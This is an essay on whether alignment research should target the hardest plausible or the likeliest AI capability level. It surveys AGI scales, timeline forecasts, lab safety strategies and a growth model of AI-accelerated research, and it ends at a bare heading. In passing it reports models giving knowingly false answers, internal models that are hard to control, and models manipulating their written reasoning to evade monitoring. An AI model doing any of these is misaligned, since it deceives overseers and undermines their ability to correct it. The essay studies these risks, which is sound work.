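# Should Alignment Research Aim at the Hardest Plausible Capability Level or the Likeliest One?

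## The question and its terms

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A research group has to decide what sort of system its methods are for. It can design them for the next model or two from the leading companies, which will probably resemble the models it can test its ideas on now. Or it can design them for a system far more capable than any person. Nobody can yet experiment on such a system, but it might arrive suddenly and leave no second chance if the first attempt to align it fails.

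The *target level* of a piece of alignment research is the capability level of the AI systems on which its methods have to work. The dispute is over whether to set it at the most demanding level that could plausibly arrive or at the level most likely to arrive. The choice affects which methods researchers can use. Suppose a research group wants to catch a model that gives false answers. If the model is about as good as a human expert, the group can pay experts to check a sample of its answers and then train it on their verdicts. That plan fails against a model that understands the subject much better than any expert, because the experts will approve some of its false answers. A method for the stronger model has to work without reliable human verdicts, which makes it harder to invent and much harder to test.

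### Alignment, AGI and superintelligence

Some researchers use "alignment" more strictly than others. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from the AI company Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. One of their examples is a model that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, and whose answers survive human scrutiny. By contrast, they would call it a mistake if an AI running a power grid burned out a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes. Capability matters in the first example because a model has to be good at a subject before it can get a wrong answer past a specialist.

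Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, though people disagree a lot about the exact definition. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine existing definitions and proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. The scale rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). The paper counts a system as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

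| Level | Performance | A narrow system at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | grammar checkers such as Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue |
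| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system at Level 5 is a *superintelligence*. Older texts call Level 4 "Virtuoso", its name until Morris and colleagues changed it in September 2025. Systems are compared with people who have the skill in question. For written English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in it. A system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so an Expert AGI may be superhuman at some tasks and poor at a few others.

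The scale has weaknesses that bear on the choice of a target. Level 5 has no upper limit, so it includes both a system slightly better than the best specialists and one that exceeds them as far as they exceed a child. A method that controls the first may do nothing against the second. Papers also differ on which humans to use for comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". The 99th percentile of working chemists is a far higher bar than the 99th percentile of school leavers tested on chemistry. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose criticism *Defining AI Agents* (2026) relays, object that the scale treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five degrees of it. Morris and colleagues point out that a system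 that becomes strong in chemical engineering before it becomes strong in ethical reasoning may be dangerous, and a single level number would not show that imbalance.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

In September 2023 the same paper rated the best chatbots at Level 1, with Level 2 performance on a few tasks such as short essays and simple code. Systems have since moved far up the scale, but very unevenly. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. That is Level 5 performance on at least one kind of task, but it does not make the model a superintelligence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the companies' internal models have yet to surpass human intellect in virtually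 every field.

Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything the two companies sell and were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurements, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap still complicates the choice of a target level, because a university group that aims one generation beyond the best public model may be aiming at a system that a company is already running.

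Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their central estimate is that the company now makes AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guess that AI itself accounts for around 80% of the speed-up.

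### Capability, difficulty, date and abruptness

People who argue about "powerful AI" often conflate how capable a system is, how hard it is to align, when it arrives and how suddenly.

Capability and difficulty tend to rise together. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens. But capability alone does not determine difficulty. Of two systems at Level 4, one might write out its reasoning in a form that a reviewer can follow, while the other reaches the same conclusions but shows little of how it got there. The second is harder to check, and Mills's sources say newer internal models are becoming more like it. The difference between the two systems comes from training choices, so a programme could in principle lower the difficulty without changing capability.

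The date of arrival can refer to different events, which could be years apart. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six that people have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, including the first system with some particular ability, the moment when AI has taken over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

Abruptness concerns how much capability rises between one chance to test and the next. A *capability jump* is a rise between two successive safety checks that is much larger than the recent trend implies. Shah and colleagues use a narrower notion, a leap in general capability while its inputs (computing power and research effort) grow gradually. They assume such leaps will not happen, but they put no limit on how fast capability might grow per calendar year. If AI begins to automate AI research and progress runs ten times faster,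 a company that tests its models every three months will still see a capability jump from one test to the next, even though capability never leapt ahead of its inputs.

An invented example shows that the date and the abruptness are independent. In one future a company reaches superintelligence in 2029 by way of twelve models, each modestly better than the one before, and it tests every model before it trains the next. The testers find a flaw in the fifth model that would have been disastrous in the twelfth, and they repair it. In another future, models stall around Level 3 until 2045, when a new training method takes the next model past every human in a single run. Researchers in the second future had sixteen more years to prepare. Yet their last round of tests covered a system much weaker than the one they now have to control, and the researchers of 2029 were never in that position. A belief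 that AI will arrive soon is therefore not, taken alone, a reason to aim at the hardest case, and a belief that it will arrive late is no reason to relax. (Speed does make an abrupt arrival easier to imagine: Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets superintelligence within a year from a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration.)

### The hardest plausible level and the likeliest level

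The *hardest plausible level* is the most capable system that developers might have to align without a chance to correct mistakes, among those a careful planner would not rule out. The definition is limited to plausible systems because a system of unlimited ability could defeat any method, so researchers would learn nothing from aiming at it. The hardest level also depends on how abruptly capability increases, since abrupt progress leaves developers fewer chances to correct mistakes. A superintelligence reached after twelve tested steps may be easier to align than a somewhat weaker system that arrives all at once. Planners must also judge how unlikely a system has to be before they rule it out. Two planners with identical beliefs will set different targets if one ignores everything below a 10% chance and the other ignores only what falls below 1%.

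The *likeliest level* is the single capability level, or path to it, with the highest probability, even if that probability is low. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast when an AI system would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from earlier in 2026. The distribution peaks in 2028, but only 27% of the probability falls by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth at each end, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Since the first tenth falls by some point in 2027, 2028 alone can hold no more than about 17%. Somebody who planned for 2028 because it was the likeliest year would therefore have at least about an 83% chance of being wrong about the year, according to the forecast.

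Ord also sorts the same forecast by US presidential term. The current term gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. The most likely year falls in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, because the result depends on the width of the intervals. The most likely capability level can likewise depend on where the boundaries between levels are drawn, and those boundaries are at least as arbitrary as calendar years. Researchers who say they aim at the most likely level should therefore explain how they drew them. Ord concludes that planners should prepare for the whole range of dates.

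The forecast changed before the year ended. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, put the chance of reaching essentially the same milestone before 2028 at 35 to 65%. METR's report was the largest reason for the change.

### Deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the decision-maker can measure the odds, as at a roulette wheel, from uncertainty, where the possible outcomes are clear enough but there is no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. His contemporary John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example of uncertainty. *Deep uncertainty* is a somewhat broader term for situations in which the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes.

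Forecasts of AI capability fit this description fairly well. Superintelligence has never arrived, so there are no past cases from which to calculate frequencies. Well-informed people disagree about the odds even when they have read the same report. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues thought that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, while Mowshowitz put the chance of that below 50%.

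They also disagree about the model, which is worse. One common method extrapolates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. They dispute whether that length grows exponentially with computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) or faster than exponentially, so that each doubling takes less extra computing than the last. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, warn that this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions". More early data may not settle it, because the two curves look alike at first.

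The forecasts also change considerably. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same team, moved the median dates for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier in a single quarter. By August the team reported little further change. METR's estimate then implied, by the team's calculation, that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up at least that large by November below 4%. Outsiders can do little to check the new figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

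Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Professional forecasters, AI experts and Todd had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. This is a decent reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but it doesn't show how abruptly it will arrive or how hard it will be to align.

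People can still write down probabilities under deep uncertainty, and Kokotajlo has written down many, with admirable openness. But a funder, a company and a government that have to agree on a research plan may each have a different number and no accepted way to choose between them. They still know enough to doubt some plans. A range of 35 to 65%, for example, is hard to square with a plan that treats expert-level AI in 2027 as impossible, though two people inside that range could still bet against each other on whether it will happen.

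## Which capability levels safety programmes have aimed at

Four organisations have published their positions on which capability level to aim at, along with their reasons. Three are the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The fourth is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for longer than the other three. MIRI and, at first, OpenAI aimed at superintelligence. Google DeepMind chose a level it could foresee, and Anthropic chose not to commit to a single level.

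### Superintelligence as the target

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. The best chatbots of the day were at Level 1 on the scale of Morris and colleagues, four levels below superintelligence. In a footnote to the team's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it chose "to aim for the more difficult target" because it had "a lot of uncertainty over the speed of development of the technology".

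Uncertainty about speed is a reason to aim at superintelligence only if the resulting methods would also work on the weaker systems that might arrive instead, or if somebody else is working on those. The argument omits this premise, but OpenAI did have other people working on weaker systems, because the new team was in addition to its existing safety work on models such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI also had a technical reason. Its main alignment method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and it expected this method to fail once models became much smarter than the people rating them. A team that aimed only at the next model could have kept succeeding for years with a technique it already expected to fail.

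The team's practical plan aimed at a lower capability level than the one in the footnote. The researchers meant to align an AI researcher of roughly human ability and then have it work out how to align stronger systems. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview from the same month, Leike expected the eventual solution for superintelligence to look quite different from the methods the team was developing, and admitted not knowing what it would be. The team's own methods therefore had to work at around human level, and somebody, probably an AI, would have to align superintelligence later.

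OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that share. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One said nobody had settled how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year or very little until the fourth year. Sutskever lost his influence after voting in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other work.

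The episode is weak evidence about whether superintelligence was a sensible target, because the team had only a fraction of its promised resources and less than a quarter of its allotted time. It is better evidence about what happens to such a team inside a company that sells AI. OpenAI needed its next product to be safe within months, whereas a method for superintelligence might not be needed for years. When Leike left, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

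MIRI's commitment to the hardest level is much older, though it does not date from its founding. MIRI gives the history in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky later decided this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it switched to a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

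MIRI's pessimism came from comparing how long alignment research would take with how much time was left. A safety method's *lead time* is the time from the decision to start developing it until it can be used. MIRI thought the lead time for aligning a smarter-than-human system was very long, because researchers understood far less than the job would require. It also thought that most of the field was working on side issues or assuming the hard part away, and that progress, including its own, was slow. Meanwhile, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years until AGI.

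Politics also began to look less hopeless. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes it as more hopeful about such agreements, but only "relatively speaking". By December MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research.

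After failing, MIRI kept its target capability level and tried to gain more time, while still funding some technical work in case it got that time. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with this balance in a dissent published with the update. She argued that research was still what the institute did best in the medium to long term, and wanted more of it to be empirical and useful to regulators.

A reader of the update made the more basic objection that perhaps ten or twenty people had ever attacked the alignment problem with original ideas, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists spent decades searching for the ether because they shared a wrong assumption, and then progress came suddenly. The objection counts against the view that unaided humans cannot solve the problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares seem to hold. It counts less against MIRI's point about timing,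 because planners cannot rely on an unpredictable breakthrough coming within nine years.

### The next several scales

OpenAI had treated the possible early arrival of powerful AI as a reason to start work on aligning superintelligence at once, but Google DeepMind drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Shah and colleagues, writing in April 2025, did not know when powerful AI would arrive but found it plausible by 2030. Since the time might be short, they wanted an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures that a company can put in place quickly whenever it needs them. A half-finished method for superintelligence would not meet that requirement. This led them to favour methods that fit the way companies already train models. They knew of approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees but doubted that these would be ready.

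Shah and colleagues use Exceptional AGI, or Level 4, as their illustrative level. They do not treat it as the threshold where danger begins, because different harms depend on different abilities. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which researchers cannot wait for a severe harm to happen before they work on it, but measures designed before they understand the system are more likely to prove unnecessary or to backfire. They therefore work on a risk if they can foresee how the ability behind it would arise, and leave other risks until there is better evidence.

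Worst-case analysis, the speciality of the Alignment Research Center, has revealed serious theoretical obstacles to supervising systems that develop concepts people cannot easily follow. Shah and colleagues still think an overseer with AI help could probably manage such a system if it is only moderately more capable than the overseer. They make no such claim about superintelligence, and they defer its novel risks. They also defer *goal drift*, in which a system reasons so powerfully while in use that it revises its basic concepts, and its goals shift as a result. In 2025 they thought models were nowhere near this, so they recommended monitoring how well models learn new things while in use.

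Shah and colleagues can defer so much because they assume that capability will not leap ahead of its inputs. Their approach therefore "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems", they write. It has to cope with what could plausibly arise "during the next several scales", and if superintelligence ever becomes a near prospect, they expect already-aligned AI systems to do much of the research on it. Those scales count from April 2025, and AI companies have used up some of them in the twenty months since, so a risk that was sensible to defer then may need attention now. Shah and colleagues do not want the whole field to plan this way. They think it suits the main safety effort of a company at the frontier, and that slower bets, including MIRI's old subject of agent foundations, deserve investment too.

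OpenAI moved towards a similar position after the Superalignment team ended. Kahn reported that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, now put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, explains this thinking. OpenAI had once pictured AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from toys to something that changes the world, but had come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the earlier view, a developer can prepare for that moment only by treating each weak system as if it were dangerous, whereas the newer view has the developer make the next system safe by learning from the current one, partly by releasing it to the public.

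Critics thought OpenAI's change of view was rather convenient. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history and of favouring release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* adds that the plan for superintelligence relies on unproven assumptions, which OpenAI should take responsibility for proving. OpenAI had already conceded part of this, saying it believed developers could use increased intelligence to align superintelligence but that this was not yet proven.

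In 2026 OpenAI's immediate target is, as in 2023, a system that does research. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) puts an automated AI researcher first among the company's three goals. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, do not expect enough progress on alignment without help from AI systems. The Superalignment team wanted an automated *alignment* researcher, but this one is meant to advance AI in general, with alignment as one of its jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the date and acknowledges that the company does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

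OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one test of the stepwise approach. A model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. It took this as support for iterative deployment, which is fair because people noticed the failures and could repair them. But the episode also shows that tests designed around earlier models missed what was new in the next one, and with a sufficiently capable model, the first such miss might not be repairable.

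OpenAI's newer proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman co-wrote and published on 30 November 2026, treats the capability level as something to choose. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards ready before each increase in capability. If every lab kept to such a limit, the hardest plausible level would fall to that limit and alignment researchers would have an easier target, but a single lab that ignored it would raise the level again.

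### Work for several scenarios at once

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts possible futures by how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, whereas the other programmes sorted them by how capable AI will be. Anthropic had found it very difficult to predict the behaviour of even near-future systems, and thought the safety of later ones would be harder still to predict. It therefore described three scenarios, without committing to one, and asked what its research would be good for in each. The research produces techniques that make AI systems safer and ways to find out how safe they are.

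| Scenario | How hard safety proves to be | Use of safer techniques | Use of better safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques largely suffice | Help developers train beneficial systems | Demonstrate that the systems are safe |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a major research effort can prevent it | Prevent the catastrophe | Make sure that the remaining risk is low |
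| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Provide evidence, by failing, that the problem is insoluble | Convince others not to build such systems |

Suppose a team learns to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. The laboratory work would be the same in every scenario, but different people would need the result. In an optimistic world, the team finds little deception, and the result reassures people who were right not to worry. In an intermediate world, it finds a deceptive model, and the developers use the finding to fix their training method. In a pessimistic world, every attempted fix fails, and the team takes its evidence to governments.

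Anthropic aimed mainly to improve the outcome in intermediate scenarios, where it thought safety research was most likely to make a large difference, and to raise the alarm in pessimistic ones. In the easier intermediate scenarios, it expected to make progress by refining Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. In the harder ones, its best hope was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a model performs internally. Anthropic gave no probabilities for the scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell how much it focused on intermediate ones because it thought they were likely, and how much because it thought research would be more valuable there.

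Anthropic also wrote in the essay that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until somebody builds very powerful AI. It concluded that it should therefore always act as though it might be in a pessimistic or nearly pessimistic world unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In a nearly pessimistic world, it might try to direct collective effort into safety research while AI progress halted.

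The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* mentions that by June 2026 Anthropic had called for the option to pause AI development. That option is worth having when nobody knows which scenario we are in, so calling for it does not imply that we are close to the pessimistic one. But the optimistic scenario, in which the techniques of 2023 were already largely sufficient, has become harder to believe, because Mills's sources described internal models that were hard to control.

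### What each programme assumes about jumps

Google DeepMind is the most explicit about its assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning that AI capabilities will improve without large, sudden jumps, and they defend this with historical base rates and evidence from recent AI progress. They accept that they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem if AI went in a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete.

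The Superalignment footnote looks like a precaution against fast progress, but the team's plan only worked if AI spent some time near human level. If one training run had gone from a weak assistant to a superintelligence, there would have been no human-level researcher to help with alignment. Leike discussed with Filan a related worry, that the automated researcher might quickly improve itself. He answered that large training runs usually take a few months, during which the team could still use the researcher. That delay limits how soon the next model arrives, but not how much more capable it is.

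OpenAI's current view is less clear. In 2025 it described a series of systems, while Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, expects "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" within a few years if development continues on its present path. Pachocki appears to mean advances as large as those of the last three years, at a pace that continues the trend. These would be capability jumps in the stricter sense only if they occurred between one safety check and the next. A developer could therefore consistently accept both statements, provided it tests often enough and stops when a test goes badly. Pachocki says that OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling if necessary.

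Anthropic wrote in 2023 that some differences between large and small models appear suddenly and unpredictably, and gave this as a reason for safety researchers to work with the largest models available. Yet its plan for pessimistic scenarios depends on some warning, because researchers must collect convincing evidence of danger before the dangerous system exists, or at least before anyone deploys it. A large enough jump in capability would leave them no time.

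MIRI's change of strategy depends the least on jumps in capability. If capability rose smoothly and passed human level in nine years, alignment research that needed thirty would still be too late. A jump would make the situation worse. Much slower progress, smooth or not, would weaken MIRI's case considerably.

### What would show that a programme had chosen wrongly

Shah and colleagues name two developments that would undermine their plan. If progress with current methods of building AI stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but the danger would also lessen, so they describe this as a relatively graceful failure. If a different method took over, they would have to rethink their approach fundamentally. People might notice either development while there was still time to change course. A sudden jump in capability, which would break the plan's assumption of continuity, might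 go unnoticed until it produced a system that their methods could not handle.

OpenAI set its Superalignment team a demanding standard, which was to produce evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. Missing that standard by mid-2027 would have shown that four years was too short, not that OpenAI had chosen the wrong capability level. The level would have been wrong if ordinary methods had kept working as models improved, so that research aimed at superintelligence added nothing. The evidence on that is mixed so far. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But OpenAI checks alignment mainly by reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and Pachocki finds that this method is becoming less reliable. This is partly because models are getting better at manipulating their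 own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Concern about roughly this kind of breakdown led OpenAI to aim high in 2023, and it has come well before superintelligence.

Anthropic's forecast is difficult to prove wrong because its scenarios for the difficulty of alignment range from very easy to impossible. The company could still have divided its effort badly, by doing too much for the middle of the range and too little for the pessimistic end. Anthropic expected the failure of its safety techniques to be a key sign of a pessimistic world. But a technique can seem to work on today's models and fail on later ones, and the essay gives no standard for what would count as "sufficient evidence" that the world is not pessimistic. Two people inside the company could read the same test results and disagree about which scenario they are in.

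MIRI would have been wrong to give up on timely research if somebody found a method that aligned a smarter-than-human system before one escaped control, but such a method would be hard to recognise. One participant in the discussion of the strategy update worried that if the next few years brought real progress, or an imitation that most people could not tell from it, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A defender of MIRI replied that its case did not rest on the claim that research would come too late alone, but admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if alignment could be solved in time.

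## How large a capability jump is plausible

A planner who aims at the hardest plausible level has to decide which scenarios to exclude. Two examples help compare ways of doing this. In the nine-month case, AI systems take over the research at a leading company and produce a superintelligence within the next nine months. In the overnight case, a model becomes superintelligent during one night of training, discovers a law of physics unknown to people and uses it to take over computers that have no network connection. Most planners would want to at least debate the nine-month case and ignore the overnight case, but it is hard to find a rule that does this without also excluding a real possibility.

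### Three ways to set a limit

One rule is to ignore any case whose probability is below a floor of, say, 1%. The overnight case falls below almost anybody's floor, but whether the nine-month case does depends on whose forecast the planner uses. In July 2026, Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world was 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a century. That leaves a 10% chance for the first three years, or 2.5% for the first nine months if spread evenly. A planner using this forecast would keep the nine-month case with a 1% floor and drop it with a 5% floor. Somebody who trusted Cotra's extrapolation, which reaches superintelligence within a year, would keep it with either floor.

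Whether a story clears the floor also depends on how detailed it is. A story that names the company, the month and the algorithm will fall below 1% even if superintelligence in 2027 is quite likely, so planners have to apply the floor to whole groups of stories that call for the same preparation. And it isn't obvious how low the floor should be. Ord points out that a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which makes a 1% floor look much too high. But if planners lower the floor whenever somebody describes a bigger disaster, it will eventually be low enough to include the overnight case again.

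Another rule is to count a jump as plausible only if a known mechanism could produce it. The nine-month case meets this test because AI already does some AI research, but the overnight case doesn't, because its crucial step is a law of physics that nobody knows. The rule is useful under deep uncertainty because people can examine a mechanism without first agreeing on a probability. Its weakness is that a jump could come from a mechanism nobody has thought of yet. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear reactions as a source of energy as "moonshine", and Shah and colleagues recount that Leo Szilard conceived of the neutron chain reaction only days later.

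Planners could instead ask whether at least some informed experts take a case seriously. The nine-month case meets that standard, and even Ord, who thinks it unlikely, doesn't rule it out. Ord thinks governments should prepare for every timeframe that experts find credible. If some volcanologists expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more, the town below needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks. But a field with thousands of researchers will contain a supporter for almost any case, and the forecasting record is poor. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions couldn't be distinguished from those of laypeople.

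The mechanism rule seems the best of these for setting the outer boundary. Experts can then judge whether the mechanism could work fast enough, and a low threshold can exclude mechanisms that are real but negligible.

### Wild stories and hidden dangers

The objection to setting no limit on capability is that the most extreme scenario would determine the plan. Someone can always imagine a system with one more power, and a planner who uses maximin (choosing the plan with the best worst case) would have to respond every time. These scenarios can also require incompatible plans, since testing might make a system dangerous in one and be necessary to keep it harmless in another. Shah and colleagues add that developers need wider safety margins when capability is less predictable, and that if anything could happen next, adequate protection would take more resources than a developer has.

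Any limit on the jumps considered plausible might exclude a real danger, though. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1959 that a machine might not be very useful until it was close to the critical size for an intelligence explosion, which would leave little warning. Planners outside the companies also apply their rules to incomplete evidence, such as the redacted version of METR's report. These are good reasons to treat the limit as provisional and to pay a few people to look for mechanisms that everyone else has missed. They are weak reasons to plan around an overnight jump, because nobody can say how to prepare for one.

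### AI that speeds up AI research

A feedback loop drives the nine-month case. AI systems do part of the work of AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems do more of the work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes loops that run through software, chip design and chip production. A company can apply a better training method to chips it already owns, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster loops earlier, so an early start would probably also mean a steeper rise to superintelligence.

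A feedback loop can still fade. Each improvement makes the AI researchers more productive, but it also uses up an easy idea, and the next one is harder to find. Shah and colleagues use a standard growth model to show which effect wins:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c. Research effort is then c × A, and substituting that for I gives

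growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate increases with A if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, so progress accelerates even without new chips. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about an eighth less time than the one before, and ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold gain) take just under three years. If r is 0.83, each doubling takes about an eighth longer, and the same gain takes nine years. So even an accelerating loop may be too slow for the nine-month case. To fit ten doublings into nine months with r at 1.2, the first would have to take less than seven weeks. Fewer doublings might be enough, but nobody knows how much a thousandfold gain in efficiency would increase capability.

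The value 0.83 is an estimate for computer chess, where the data are best. It comes from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, which Shah and colleagues rely on. Its standard error is 0.15, so the true value could well be above 1. In four other areas, including computer vision, the median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model ignores the need for experiments, which use a lot of computing power, so it makes the loop look too fast. It also assumes that nobody adds any chips, which makes the loop look too slow.

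Surveys of AI researchers are also inconclusive. Shah and colleagues cite survey results in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

### How strong the loop is in 2026

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, based largely on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. One explanation for that drop is that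 Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if the code is as good as it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling each researcher's output need not double the pace of progress. In the growth model, doubling research effort multiplies the pace by 2^λ, which is about 1.5 if λ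 is 0.6.

A doubled pace is good evidence that the loop has started, but it doesn't give the value of r, because people still do part of the research and the companies keep adding chips.

### Whether the loop will explode

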